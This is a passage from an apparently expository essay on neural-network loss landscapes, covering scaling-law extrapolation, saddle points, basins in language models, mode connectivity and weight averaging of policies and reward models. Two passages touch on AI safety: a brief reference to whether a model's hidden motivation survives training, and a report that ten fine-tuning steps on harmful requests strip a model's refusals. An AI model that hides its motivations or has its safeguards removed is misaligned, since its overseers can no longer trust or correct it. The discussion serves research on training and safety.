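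Ten toys with the weaker ratio would raise the probability to 76%, but only if their results were independent. Orzack and Sober object that models can agree because they share an assumption. If that is why all ten toys show B, the last nine add no evidence and the probability stays at 53%.

A purely mathematical toy is an extreme case. The softmax model produces a growing lead whether or not language models do, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1 for anyone who can already do the algebra. Others can learn what the assumptions imply by running the simulation, as Lehtinen argues, but evidence about language models has to come from studying them directly.

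### Climbing the ladder of scale

Developers rarely jump from a toy straight to their largest model. They train models at several sizes, fit a trend and predict the next size. They often write the scaling law for the loss as

$$L(N) = E + A N^{-\alpha}$$

where N is again the number of parameters and E is the loss that would remain however large the model became. Three noise-free runs are enough to find E, A and α.

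The fit matters because rankings can change with size. Let n be a model's size relative to the smallest run, and compare two training recipes, one with a loss of 2 + n^(−1/2) and another with a loss of 2.05 + 0.8n^(−1/2):

| Relative size | Loss, first recipe | Loss, second recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 2.85 |
| 4 | 2.50 | 2.45 |
| 16 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 100 | 2.10 | 2.13 |

The second recipe is better in the two smallest runs and worse at size 100. A fit to the first three rows would predict this reversal, but small errors in the losses can make the prediction wrong. If random variation raised the first recipe's loss at size 16 from 2.25 to 2.27, the fit would predict a loss of 2.14 at size 100, which would lead us to choose the wrong recipe.

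Magnusson and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, trained models of up to 1 billion parameters on 25 datasets to measure how reliably small training runs show which dataset is better for a larger model. The ranking of datasets at 150 million parameters correctly predicted the better of two datasets at 1 billion in about 80% of comparisons. They also tried eight methods for fitting a trend across sizes, but none gave better decisions than ranking at a single size for the same amount of computing power.

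Small runs can also mislead because of how researchers set them up. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang et al., 2025) found that minor changes to training settings could reverse which dataset looked better, because each dataset has its own best settings. Lowering the learning rate in the small runs made their rankings of datasets agree much more closely with those from well-tuned larger models.

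Performance on particular tasks is harder to extrapolate than loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing results and found predictable trends only 39% of the time. Seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could alter the trend completely.

For reinforcement learning, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) is more encouraging. In experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total, performance followed an S-shaped curve as compute increased. Curves fitted to the early part of a 100,000 GPU-hour run predicted its later performance. Training recipes differed in the maximum performance they approached as well as in how fast they improved, so a recipe that led early could fall behind later. These predictions were mainly about longer training, though, which is a smaller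 step than moving to a much larger model.

These trends track loss or test scores, so they would not show whether a hidden motivation survives training. A ladder for the three-action model would have to track the ratio between equally rewarded strategies at each size. Diaz-Rodriguez recommends varying the factor that should control the effect if the idea is right, which here is the starting ratio. If the lead grew at a similar or steadily changing rate across several sizes, premise 3 would be much safer to assume for the next size. The trend might still break at some size, as it did in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, where the larger model settled on a different format.

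Only developers can take the last of these steps, because only they can make the measurements that Simon and colleagues consider easy. With a closed model, outsiders can usually sample only the finished policy. They can't measure how often the model used each strategy before reinforcement learning, what reward each output received, or how the ratio changed from step to step. They often don't know the learning rate or the number of samples per prompt either. Open weights let them measure the curvature at the end of training, but they can't reconstruct the path training took without earlier checkpoints, the original data and the reward functions.

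## Local minima, saddle points and the effect of dimension

Researchers long feared that neural networks would get stuck in poor local minima during training. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) illustrates this fear with a ball that rolls into a shallow valley and stays there while a deeper one lies elsewhere. Early experience seemed to support the fear, since small networks trained unreliably in the late 1980s and early 1990s. *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* (Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues, 2014) notes that this helped turn researchers towards methods whose loss surfaces have no separate valleys. Yet large networks that start from different random points usually end up performing about equally well. In 2014, several groups argued that the picture of the ball was misleading because a surface over two variables has too few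 dimensions.

### The chance that every direction curves upwards

A critical point, where all the slopes are zero, is a minimum only if every curvature there is positive. There is one curvature for each variable, so a network with a billion parameters has a billion. If the sign of each curvature were an independent coin flip, a critical point would have a 1 in 4 chance of being a minimum with two variables and a 1 in 1,024 chance with ten.

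Coin flips understate the difficulty, because the curvatures are eigenvalues of one matrix, the Hessian, and eigenvalues of a random matrix tend to keep apart. The standard random model is a symmetric matrix whose entries are normally distributed around zero. With two variables, we can write it as

$$\begin{pmatrix} m+d & b \\ b & m-d \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \lambda = m \pm \sqrt{d^2+b^2}$$

In the standard version, m, d and b are independent and have the same variance, so the point (m, d, b) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. Both eigenvalues are positive if m is greater than √(d² + b²), which means the point lies inside a cone around the m-axis with a half-angle of 45 degrees. This cone covers (1 − cos 45°)/2, or 14.6%, of all directions.

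For large n, Dean and Majumdar, in *Large Deviations of Extreme Eigenvalues of Random Matrices*, derived the approximation

$$P(\text{all } n \text{ eigenvalues positive}) \approx e^{-\frac{\ln 3}{4} n^2} \approx e^{-0.27 n^2}$$

They treat the eigenvalues as electric charges that repel one another along a line. Forcing all the charges to one side of zero squeezes every pair closer together, and the number of pairs grows roughly as n². Chiani (2015), in *On the probability that all eigenvalues of Gaussian, Wishart, and double Wishart*, gives exact values for comparison:

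| Variables | Coin flips | Dean and Majumdar's formula | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.146 |
| 10 | 0.00098 | 1.2 × 10⁻¹² | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 100 | 7.9 × 10⁻³¹ | 1.6 × 10⁻¹¹⁹³ | 2.7 × 10⁻¹²¹⁰ |

For ten variables, the formula overestimates the probability of a minimum by a factor of about 50. With or without correcting this error, a minimum is common with two variables and extremely unlikely with ten.

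Even if nearly all critical points were saddles, gradient descent could still end in a bad minimum, because it heads downhill. The argument therefore also needs evidence that most minima have a low loss. *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (Dauphin et al., 2014) takes this from work by the physicists Bray and Dean on random Gaussian functions. In these functions, the curvatures at a critical point are spread around an average that rises as the loss falls. So critical points with a high loss almost always have some downward directions, and almost all minima have a loss close to the lowest possible.

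### What researchers tested in 2014

Dauphin and colleagues checked this prediction on small networks, including one trained on handwritten digits shrunk to 10 by 10 pixels. They collected critical points using Newton's method, which moves towards saddles as well as minima. As predicted, points with higher loss had a larger fraction of negative curvatures. But the curvatures did not follow the semicircular distribution of a Gaussian random matrix, and many were close to zero.

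They concluded that saddle points were the real obstacle, because they can slow training without trapping it. Near a saddle with a downward curvature of size λ, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the saddle in that direction by 1 + ηλ. With a learning rate η of 0.1, that distance takes about 145 steps to grow from a millionth to 1 if λ is 1, but about 13,800 if λ is 0.01. The loss hardly changes during that time, so the network appears to be stuck in a minimum. In one experiment, ordinary training of a network with seven hidden layers stalled at an error of 1.0. Dauphin and colleagues then switched to a method that takes larger steps in directions of low curvature, and the error fell to 0.57, which showed that the first method had not stalled at a minimum.

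Choromanska and colleagues tried to explain why results about random functions should apply to networks at all. They linked the loss to a spin glass, a physicist's model of a magnet whose parts interact at random. In a network of ReLU neurons, the output is a sum over all the paths from an input to the output. Each path contributes its input multiplied by the weights along the way, provided that every neuron on it is active. After several simplifications, the loss becomes, apart from constants,

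$$\mathcal{L}(w) = \frac{1}{\Lambda^{(H-1)/2}} \sum_{i_1,\dots,i_H=1}^{\Lambda} X_{i_1 \dots i_H}\, w_{i_1} w_{i_2} \cdots w_{i_H}$$

where H is the number of layers, Λ the number of distinct weights, and each X an independent normal random number. Mathematicians had already proved that, when Λ is large, the minima of this function lie in a narrow band above the lowest value, and that critical points above the band have many downward directions. The number of critical points does grow with Λ. With three layers, it grows roughly as e^(0.35Λ), which is far too slow to make up for a chance that falls as e^(−0.27Λ²).

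Choromanska and colleagues call these drastic simplifications "possibly unrealistic". A network with 100 inputs, 500 hidden neurons and one output has 50,000 paths. These paths share only 100 input values, but the model gives each path its own independent value. It also assumes that every path is equally likely to be active, whatever the input. *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions* (Baskerville, Keating and colleagues, 2020) removes the restriction to ReLU but still describes the original link as depending on "very strong assumptions". According to *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023), more recent research has stopped trying to derive explicit links of this kind and uses spin glasses as a convenient setting for studying gradient descent on complicated surfaces.

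The experiments by Choromanska and colleagues do not depend on those assumptions. They trained 1,000 networks on scaled-down images of digits, with between 25 and 500 neurons in a single hidden layer. Small networks often ended with a poor loss, but results varied less as networks grew. The old worry about poor local minima was therefore reasonable for the small networks that prompted it. The correlation between training loss and test loss also fell from 0.76 in the smallest networks to 0.41 in the largest, so finding the lowest minimum would have mattered less as networks grew.

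In *Qualitatively characterizing neural network optimization problems*, Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014) measured the loss along the straight line between a network's starting weights and its trained weights. In most of their seven models, the loss fell smoothly. One model had a low barrier near the start, and another had a local minimum with a high loss that training had avoided. They concluded that these tasks were "relatively easy to optimize", and showed that a network with two weights and output w₁w₂x gives curves of the same shape. If the input and target are both 1 and both weights equal t, the loss is ½(1 − t²)², which falls steadily as t goes from 0 to 1.

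The smooth slope turned out to be specific to easy problems. Frankle (2020), in *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"*, repeated the test on larger image classifiers, up to ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs. He found the same slope as before for handwritten digits. For ResNet-50, the test loss stayed near its initial value along the line until it dropped at the trained weights. When he started the line from partly trained weights instead, barriers appeared after about 256 of 112,590 training steps and were gone by step 50,000.

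Adding layers to the two-weight toy makes the plateau less surprising. With 50 layers, the loss along the line becomes ½(1 − t⁵⁰)². At t = 0.9 it is 99% of its initial value, compared with 4% for two layers. ResNet-50 has shortcuts between layers and other features that this toy lacks, so the resemblance may be a coincidence. Even so, the match on digits did not justify extending the two-weight picture to deeper networks. Frankle's barriers do not justify the old worry either, because training can follow a curve around a barrier on a straight line.

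### A small network without bad minima and a large one with them

Small networks can lack bad minima and large ones can have them, contrary to what we should expect if high dimension were the reason that networks avoid bad minima.

The two-weight network has no bad minimum even though its surface has only two dimensions. Its loss is ½(1 − w₁w₂)², and the slopes are zero only where w₁w₂ = 1, which gives zero loss, and at the origin. The curvatures at the origin are 1 and −1, so it is a saddle. Goodfellow and colleagues note that deep linear networks of any size also have only global minima. This follows from how the weights combine and does not depend on randomness.

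In the other direction, we can construct a network of any size that does have a bad minimum. Take n ReLU neurons and a constant c:

$$f(x) = c + \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i \max(0, w_i x)$$

Suppose there are two training examples, where the correct output is 1 for x = 1 and 3 for x = 3. A single active neuron can fit both perfectly. But if every w_i is negative, every neuron outputs zero and the network can only output c. The loss is then lowest at c = 2, where the average squared error is 1. Slightly changing the other weights leaves the neurons switched off, so no small step lowers the loss. This is a flat local minimum, and it exists however large n is.

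The chance of starting there, however, falls as the network grows. If each w_i is equally likely to be positive or negative, all the neurons start switched off with probability 1/4 when n is 2 and about 10⁻³⁰ when n is 100. This calculation ignores the possibility that training switches neurons off later. So large networks can have bad minima, but they may still be very unlikely to end up in one.

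### Why the Gaussian premise fails

The Hessian of a trained network typically has a bulk of eigenvalues near zero and a few much larger ones. A Gaussian random matrix has neither feature, and the equations of training show why. For a network with one output and a loss that averages ½(f_i − y_i)² over m examples, the Hessian is

$$H = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \nabla f_i \nabla f_i^\top + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} (f_i - y_i)\,\nabla^2 f_i$$

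The first sum has no negative eigenvalues and at most m positive ones. When many examples have similar gradients, their contributions add up and produce a few large outliers. The second sum can have eigenvalues of either sign, but it is zero if the network fits every example exactly. A network with a billion parameters that perfectly fits a million examples therefore has at least 999 million curvatures of exactly zero and no negative ones. In a Gaussian matrix of that size, about half a billion eigenvalues would be negative.

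This formula also weakens the best evidence for the random-function argument. Dauphin and colleagues found that negative curvatures became more common as the loss rose. But negative curvature can come only from the second sum, which is multiplied by the errors, so we would expect a similar trend even in a network whose loss was nothing like a random Gaussian function.

The 2014 conclusion therefore seems to have been roughly right. Poor minima do matter less in large networks, as Choromanska and colleagues' experiments suggest, but spare parameters are a more plausible explanation than random curvatures. For instance, if a network is linear in its parameters, its squared-error loss is a bowl with no bad minima, and with enough parameters the bottom of the bowl is at zero loss. Real networks learn features, so they are not linear in their parameters, and this is not a general proof either.

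Language models are different again, because they do not fit their pretraining text perfectly and negative curvature persists during pretraining. In the three-action model of reinforcement learning, the gradient for each logit is p_i(r_i − R̄), and a softmax never makes a probability exactly zero, so the gradient can vanish only if all the rewards are equal. With unequal rewards there is no critical point, and the policy cannot be trapped in a bad optimum. Reward can still level off for a long time if the best action is rare, so a plateau in a real run does not by itself show that the policy has reached a local optimum.

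### What a random slice can't show

High dimension does have a lasting effect on what we can see. Random slices hid the saddles in Böttcher and Wheeler's tests because they average over all the curvatures. For a random direction v of length 1, the expected curvature is

$$\mathbb{E}[v^\top H v] = \frac{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_n}{n} = \frac{\mathrm{trace}(H)}{n}$$

Suppose a model's loss has zero curvature in a billion directions and a curvature of 100 in another 100. The average curvature along a random direction is 10,000 divided by a billion, or 0.00001. Raising the loss by 0.01 would take a move of about 45 along a typical random direction but only 0.014 along one of the 100 curved directions. If those 100 curvatures were −100 instead, a random slice would look just as flat and would not show the directions in which the loss falls steeply.

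Trying more random directions hardly helps. In this example, the curvature typically varies by only about 14% from one random direction to another, so ten random slices would agree closely and all miss the steep directions. Their agreement is evidence about the curvature in random directions, not in the directions training follows, which are not random.

### Basins in language models

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) report the most extensive recent measurements of this kind in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*. They added random noise to all the weights of language models and tested their general knowledge, mathematics, coding and refusal of harmful requests. The models included Llama and Mistral models with about 8 billion parameters and six Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion.

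For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.0015 left the scores for mathematics (84%) and general knowledge (76%) unchanged. The coding score fell from 88% to 80% at 0.003, to 45% at 0.005 and to zero at 0.006. Chen and colleagues call the stable region a basin. The smallest model hardly had one, and the 32-billion-parameter model's was nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion-parameter model's.

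They then searched for the most damaging direction for steps of the same length. Every score collapsed along that direction at the smallest step they tried. The landscape is flat over a broad range in almost every direction but very steep in at least one, as in the example with 100 steep directions.

Fine-tuning directions fell between these extremes, depending on the data. The direction from the 7-billion-parameter model to an official long-context version resembled a random one. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a general set of instructions, gave a direction with a narrower stable region. Ten steps of fine-tuning on harmful requests gave a direction along which the model quickly lost its refusals but kept its other abilities. Moving along the gradient from deliberately insecure code also damaged refusals sooner than moving along the gradient from secure code, although general knowledge was about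 equally stable along both.

The distance a model moves is therefore a poor guide to whether it keeps its abilities. Noise of 0.003 moves 7 billion weights by 0.003 × √(7 billion), or about 251 in total, which Chen and colleagues take as the size of the basin:

| Change to the weights | Distance moved |
|---|---|
| Random noise of 0.003 | 251 |
| Fine-tuning on harmful requests | 0.071 |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, higher learning rate | 3.14 |
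| Official long-context version | 152 |
| DeepSeek's version of the Qwen mathematics model | 359 |

The paper claims that all common fine-tuning stays inside the basin, but DeepSeek's version moved a distance of more than 251. More importantly, fine-tuning on harmful requests moved the weights by less than a three-thousandth of that distance. The paper also proves a limit on how much any fine-tuning can reduce a model's score when that score is averaged over random noise. It estimates that this guarantee holds only up to a distance of about 0.01, and every run in its table went further.

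An experiment on training gives better evidence that the stable region matters. Chen and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 127 million parameters while adding noise to its weights, which widened the region. Fine-tuning on Alpaca then raised its loss on the original kind of text from 2.97 to 3.37, while the loss of a normally trained model rose from 2.94 to 3.49. They conclude that resistance to random noise predicts resistance to forgetting, but one of their comparisons does not fit this. A model trained with dropout, a different kind of noise, withstood random changes to its weights better than the normal model, with a loss of 4.97 against 7.41 at the largest change. When they fine-tuned both on web text, the dropout model forgot more, with a loss of 10.42 against 8.53 at the same distance.

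Part of the flatness also comes from how Chen and colleagues score the models. They mark each answer right or wrong, so if a model gives the right answer a probability of 80% and its only rival 20%, noise can lower the 80% almost to 50% without changing the score. The loss on that answer would rise from 0.22 to almost 0.69. When they measured likelihoods instead, the surface was smooth and curved, with no flat region at the bottom. They argue that this scoring threshold doesn't fully explain the stability, because models with noisy weights often worded a refusal differently but still refused.

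In the two-valley picture, a basin is the set of starting points from which a ball rolls to the same valley floor. Chen and colleagues did not test whether pretrained models sit in a basin of this kind, because they never trained the noisy models to see whether they returned. They also accept that a pretrained model has probably not reached a minimum and that some directions still lead down. Their results support a narrower meaning of "basin", a region where most random changes do not affect benchmark scores. A ball needs a push to leave a valley, but an optimizer follows the gradient on the data it is given, and the wrong data can lead it straight out of the region.

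## Mode connectivity: are good solutions isolated?

The two-valley picture suggests that training the same network twice from different random starts produces solutions in separate valleys with a ridge between them. Researchers call each trained solution a mode, and two modes are connected if the loss stays low along some path between them. In a network with one linear unit, the solutions are separated as the picture suggests, but adding a second unit connects them.

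The network with one unit is the two-weight network from earlier, here with output abx and loss (ab − 1)². The solutions of ab = 1 form two branches, one with both weights positive and one with both negative. Every path from (1, 1) to (−1, −1) has to pass through a = 0, where the loss is 1, so the loss must rise to at least 1 along the way.

With two units, the output is (ab + cd)x and the loss is (ab + cd − 1)². The solutions (1, 1, 0, 0) and (−1, −1, 0, 0) are now joined by the path

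$$(a,b,c,d) = (\cos t, \cos t, \sin t, \sin t), \qquad 0 \le t \le \pi$$

The loss is zero along the whole path because cos²t + sin²t = 1. Halfway along, at (0, 0, 1, 1), the second unit produces the entire output, so the first can change sign without raising the loss. The straight line between the same endpoints passes through the origin, where the loss is 1.

The other solutions belong to the same connected set. Writing a = p + q, b = p − q, c = r + s and d = r − s turns ab + cd = 1 into p² + r² = 1 + q² + s². From any solution, we can shrink q and s to zero while adjusting p and r to keep the equation true, until we reach the circle p² + r² = 1. With one unit, the same steps lead to two separate points, p = 1 and p = −1.

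The ridge on the straight line also depends on how we write the weights down. Flipping the signs of both weights in a unit leaves their product unchanged, so (−1, −1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0) are the same network written in two ways. Flipping the signs in one of them makes the endpoints coincide. We can therefore avoid the ridge either by going around it or by rewriting one of the networks this way.

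### Curves, straight lines and permutations

In 2018, Garipov et al. and Draxler et al. found low-loss paths between independently trained image classifiers. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, note that Garipov et al.'s curves joined networks even when the straight line between them crossed a high loss barrier. Draxler et al. added points along the straight line and trained them until the loss along the resulting bent line was low.

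*Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (Yao, Zhang and Tian, 2026) reports that these early methods could not connect every pair of networks, and that the code released for Garipov and colleagues' method contains an error, so its paths are not always valid. Newer methods still find connecting paths. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) describes one between two networks trained separately to add numbers modulo 97. Accuracy stayed above 99.85% along the path, and ten repetitions gave similar results.

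A straight path is harder to find but more useful, because its midpoint is simply the average of the two sets of weights. Researchers measure how far two models are from having one by the loss barrier:

$$\max_{0 \le \lambda \le 1} L\big(\lambda\theta_A + (1-\lambda)\theta_B\big) - \tfrac12\big(L(\theta_A) + L(\theta_B)\big)$$

In 2020, Frankle and colleagues found that this barrier can be close to zero if two runs share the early part of training before separating. Networks trained separately from the start usually have a high barrier between them. In 2021, Entezari and colleagues conjectured that this barrier comes from the order of the neurons. Training doesn't fix which neuron does which job, and a layer of n neurons has n! equivalent orderings. In the two-unit network, (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) differ only in the order of the units, but the loss at their midpoint is 1/4.

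Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa tested the conjecture in *Git Re-Basin* (2022) by matching up the neurons of two image classifiers before averaging their weights. The barrier fell to zero for very wide networks but not for networks of normal width. *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) reports that the result required layer normalization and networks 16 to 32 times wider than the standard ones. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) then found that the barrier nearly vanishes at sufficient width even without matching. So width seems to account for much of the effect that the conjecture attributed to neuron order.

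### Aligning transformers

Reordering neurons is one of several changes that leave a transformer's outputs the same. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) also uses others, and the two-unit network has simple versions of them. Multiplying a by any nonzero number m and dividing b by m leaves ab unchanged, and the sign flip is the case m = −1. An attention head allows the same change with an invertible matrix in place of m. Rotating the residual stream, the shared vector that carries information between a transformer's layers, also leaves the outputs unchanged if we adjust every layer's weights to match. Moving around the zero-loss circle is a rotation of this kind, in which (a, c) and (b, d) turn together.

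Theus and colleagues trained these transformations to reduce the loss partway between two models. When they allowed only permutations in the residual stream, barriers of 0.45 remained for small image transformers and 1.58 for a six-layer version of GPT-2. Rotations reduced both much further. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, took the method to about 7 billion parameters by transforming both models rather than one:

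| Pair of models | Barrier before alignment | Barrier after alignment | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image transformers, CIFAR-10 | 1.69 | 0.00 | Theus and colleagues |
| GPT-2, six layers | 4.35 | 0.41 | Theus and colleagues |
| Pythia, 1B | 4.60 | 0.23 | Li and Shen |
| Pythia, 6.9B | 3.74 | 0.18 | Li and Shen |
| OLMo, 7B | 8.10 | 1.53 | Li and Shen |

A barrier of 0.18 raises perplexity, the exponential of the loss, from about 13 at the two ends to 15.7 in the middle. One of the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia models scores 15.9, so averaging the two larger models produces a model that performs about as well as one a fifth of the size. The OLMo result also shows that size alone does not guarantee a low barrier.

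Li and Shen trained the alignment on WikiText and measured these barriers on a held-out part of it. A tenth of the way along the aligned path, the Pythia-6.9B perplexity is 9.7, well below that of either endpoint. The transformations cannot change what the endpoints compute, so the alignment probably lowers perplexity by fitting the models between them to WikiText. On SciQ, a set of science questions, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model scores 83.9%, while a merged model scores 64.4% after alignment and 35.5% without it.

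Small improvements near the endpoints can occur without such fitting. Kiss and colleagues aligned image classifiers using only their weights, then moved each one a tenth of the way towards its partner. This raised test accuracy by 0.18 percentage points on average for networks 16 times the normal width. The "brief peaks" in the paper's title are these gains in accuracy, not barriers in loss. Moving the same distance in a random direction brought no gain. The effect is much smaller than on the Pythia path, where the loss fell by about 0.3.

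### Low loss and different behaviour

A path can have a low training loss and still pass through worse models. Yao and colleagues connected two image generators trained on photographs of flowers. They moved the first model towards the second a few layers at a time, retraining after each move. The training loss along the path never exceeded 0.03, whereas it reached 0.17 with Draxler and colleagues' older method. But the test loss reached 0.15, not far below the older method's 0.18, and the models along the path generally produced poorer images than the two original models.

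Every solution of ab + cd = 1 in the two-unit example computes the same function, but a linear model with two inputs can have solutions that behave differently. Suppose its output is ux₁ + vx₂, where x₁ stands for an object's shape and x₂ for its background, and the two always agree in the training data. Every model with u + v = 1 then fits the training data perfectly, so the loss is zero all along the straight line from (1, 0), which uses only shape, to (0, 1), which uses only background. But if the cues disagree, so that x₂ = −x₁, the two endpoint models give opposite answers.

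Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, built a version of this with real networks. They added a small box to photographs, with its position indicating the correct label, and trained some classifiers with the box and some without. They easily found curved low-loss paths between the two kinds of classifier, although only the first kind relied on the box. They found no straight low-loss paths, even after permuting neurons.

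They conclude that if no straight low-loss path connects two models once symmetries are accounted for, the models work by different mechanisms. Song and Zheng present the converse as their finding, that a straight low-loss path implies similar mechanisms, but the shape-and-background model is a counterexample. A barrier that remains after alignment may be a sign that two models work differently, but models can also work differently with no barrier between them.

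Language models fine-tuned from the same starting point can also end up on opposite sides of a barrier. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) studied copies of BERT, an early language model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of their training data and in the random starting weights of a new output layer. The copies formed two clusters, with low loss along straight lines between copies in the same cluster and barriers between the clusters.

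Models in one cluster tended to ignore word order, while those in the other relied more on syntax. A model that ignores word order may label "The dog was scared by the cat" as following from "The dog scared the cat" because the sentences share the same main words. A model's cluster predicted its performance on sentences designed to expose such shortcuts much better than the sharpness of its minimum did. Juneja and colleagues also followed copies fine-tuned on a related task, identifying duplicate questions. As training continued, the copies near the middle of a cluster moved further from the other cluster. The valley picture describes this experiment fairly well, at least along straight lines.

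### Averaging fine-tuned models and policies

Developers often average the weights of models fine-tuned from one pretrained model, a practice known as merging. Song and Zheng argue that this works because fine-tuned copies usually stay in the same low-loss basin and their neurons keep the roles they acquired in pretraining, so no alignment is necessary. They also give a limit on how much averaging can raise the loss:

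$$L\Big(\frac{\theta_1+\theta_2}{2}\Big) - \frac{L(\theta_1)+L(\theta_2)}{2} \;\le\; \frac{K}{8}\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|^2$$

Here K is the surface's largest curvature, of either sign. If K is 100, two models 0.07 apart can lose at most 0.06 by averaging. For models 3 apart, the limit is 112, which is too large to be useful. Fine-tuning on the Alpaca instructions moved Chen and colleagues' model a distance of about 3. The formula shows why closeness helps, but it can't explain why merging succeeds at larger distances.

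Ramé and colleagues have applied averaging to RLHF. Their *Rewarded soups* (2023) trains a separate policy for each of several rewards, all from the same starting model, and averages the weights to get a compromise. A softmax model with one logit per output shows why this could work. With a KL penalty, the best policies for rewards r₁ and r₂ are, as before, proportional to π_ref e^(r₁/β) and π_ref e^(r₂/β). Averaging their logits gives

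$$\pi_{\text{merged}}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{(r_1(y)+r_2(y))/2\beta}$$

which is exactly the best policy for the average of the two rewards.

Suppose there are three possible answers, and the reference policy gives them equal probability. The first reward scores them 1, 0 and 0.8, and the second scores them 0, 1 and 0.8. If β is 0.1, each separately trained policy mostly chooses the answer its reward scores highest, and chooses the third answer only 12% of the time. Averaging the two policies' weights produces a merged policy that chooses the third answer, a compromise between the two rewards, 91% of the time. Switching at random between the two policies would leave it at 12%.

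In a language model, averaging weights is the same as averaging logits only if the logits are nearly linear in the weights over the distance between the policies. This may hold for some fine-tuning, but it need not hold for a long reinforcement learning run. *Rewarded soups* tested weight averaging on a 7-billion-parameter language model, and the merged policies offered useful compromises between the rewards.

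Ramé and colleagues' *WARM* (2024) averages reward models instead. On a summarization task, a policy trained against the averaged reward model won 79.4% of comparisons with a policy trained against a single one. Averaging reduces errors that differ between reward models, but not errors they share, such as a bias towards long summaries. If each model's error is the sum of a shared part and an independent part, both with variance 1, averaging ten models reduces the expected squared error from 2 to 1.1, and adding more models cannot reduce it below 1.

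Juneja and colleagues' result suggests another possible failure, because a reward model, much like their classifiers, is typically a language model with a new output layer. If two reward models are in different clusters, their average may lie on a barrier and be worse than either. Developers can check for this by testing the averaged model on human comparisons held out of training.

*WARP* (2024), also by Ramé and colleagues, averages policies from several reinforcement learning runs, then moves the result partway back towards the starting model. This gives up some reward to stay closer to that model. The method works only if the models along the straight line back to the start are good, so developers need to test those models too.

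### When separate valleys remain

Whether solutions are connected depends on how much loss we tolerate. In the one-unit network, the two branches are connected if we tolerate a loss above 1. Language models never reach zero loss on their pretraining text, so a claim that their solutions are connected means little without a loss threshold.

Whether solutions are connected also depends on the data. If the training set includes cases where shape and background disagree, and shape gives the correct answer, then only (1, 0) has zero loss. The line of solutions shrinks to that point, and the model that uses only the background is no longer a solution. Extra units make solutions easier to connect because they leave more freedom to change the weights while still fitting the data, but adding data can reduce that freedom.

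*Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows that the optimizer can also break up a connected set of solutions. AdamW is a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights, and if it converges, no single weight exceeds a limit set by the strength of the shrinkage. Muon, a newer optimizer, instead limits the largest singular value of each weight matrix.

Suppose AdamW's limit is 0.8 in the two-unit network. Then p and r cannot exceed 0.8 in size, and since p² + r² is at least 1, neither can fall below 0.6 in size. Neither can pass through zero to change sign, so the solutions split into four separate pieces. Muon limits the lengths of (a, c) and (b, d), and a limit of 1 leaves the whole circle intact. Adding a third unit reconnects AdamW's pieces, because two units can then produce the required output while the other passes through zero.

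Zhang and colleagues prove a similar result for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. The solutions that satisfy one optimizer's limit form a connected set if the network has enough neurons. For a network with only two neurons, they construct a dataset on which every path from an AdamW solution to a Muon solution reaches a loss of at least 1/2.

They found no comparable barrier between small GPT-2 models with 30 to 50 million parameters. For pairs trained with AdamW, straight paths between the aligned models had barriers of 0.26 to 0.45, depending on the dataset, but adding a single bend reduced these to 0.04 to 0.06. On a bent path from an AdamW model to a Muon model, the loss stayed between 3.48 and 3.55 at the points they report.

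Even where no ridge separates the solutions, training does not move freely between them. In the two-unit network, gradient descent with very small steps changes p and r at the same relative rate, so their ratio stays constant. Training that starts at (0.03, 0.03, 0.01, 0.01) ends near (0.95, 0.95, 0.32, 0.32), and swapping the units at the start swaps them at the end. The slope is zero on the circle, so the network stays at the point where it arrives.

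Real networks have far more room for endpoints to differ. Yunis trained over 300 copies of LeNet, a small image classifier, that shared an early phase of training and then separated. The average of the copies had a lower loss than the individual copies, yet the copies were spread over about as many dimensions as their number allowed. If the valley floor is connected, no ridge blocks the way between solutions, which removes one reason to expect early training to determine the final model. But the starting point can still determine where on the floor training stops, and models at different points may behave differently outside the training data.

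## Quadratic and convex models of how the learning rate acts

Valleys, saddles and connecting paths are features of the surface alone, but developers also choose a learning rate η. Most of the examples so far assumed very small steps, which avoids that choice. Two simple models deal with larger steps. On a quadratic bowl, training diverges if the learning rate is too high for the curvature, but real networks often train at about this limit without diverging. Theory about convex surfaces, which have no separate valleys, reproduces the shape of neural networks' loss curves closely enough to help developers choose learning rates, even though its assumptions don't hold for them.

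### The limit on a quadratic bowl

Take the loss ½Sx², where S is the curvature. The slope at x is Sx, so one step of gradient descent gives

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta S x_t = (1-\eta S)\,x_t$$

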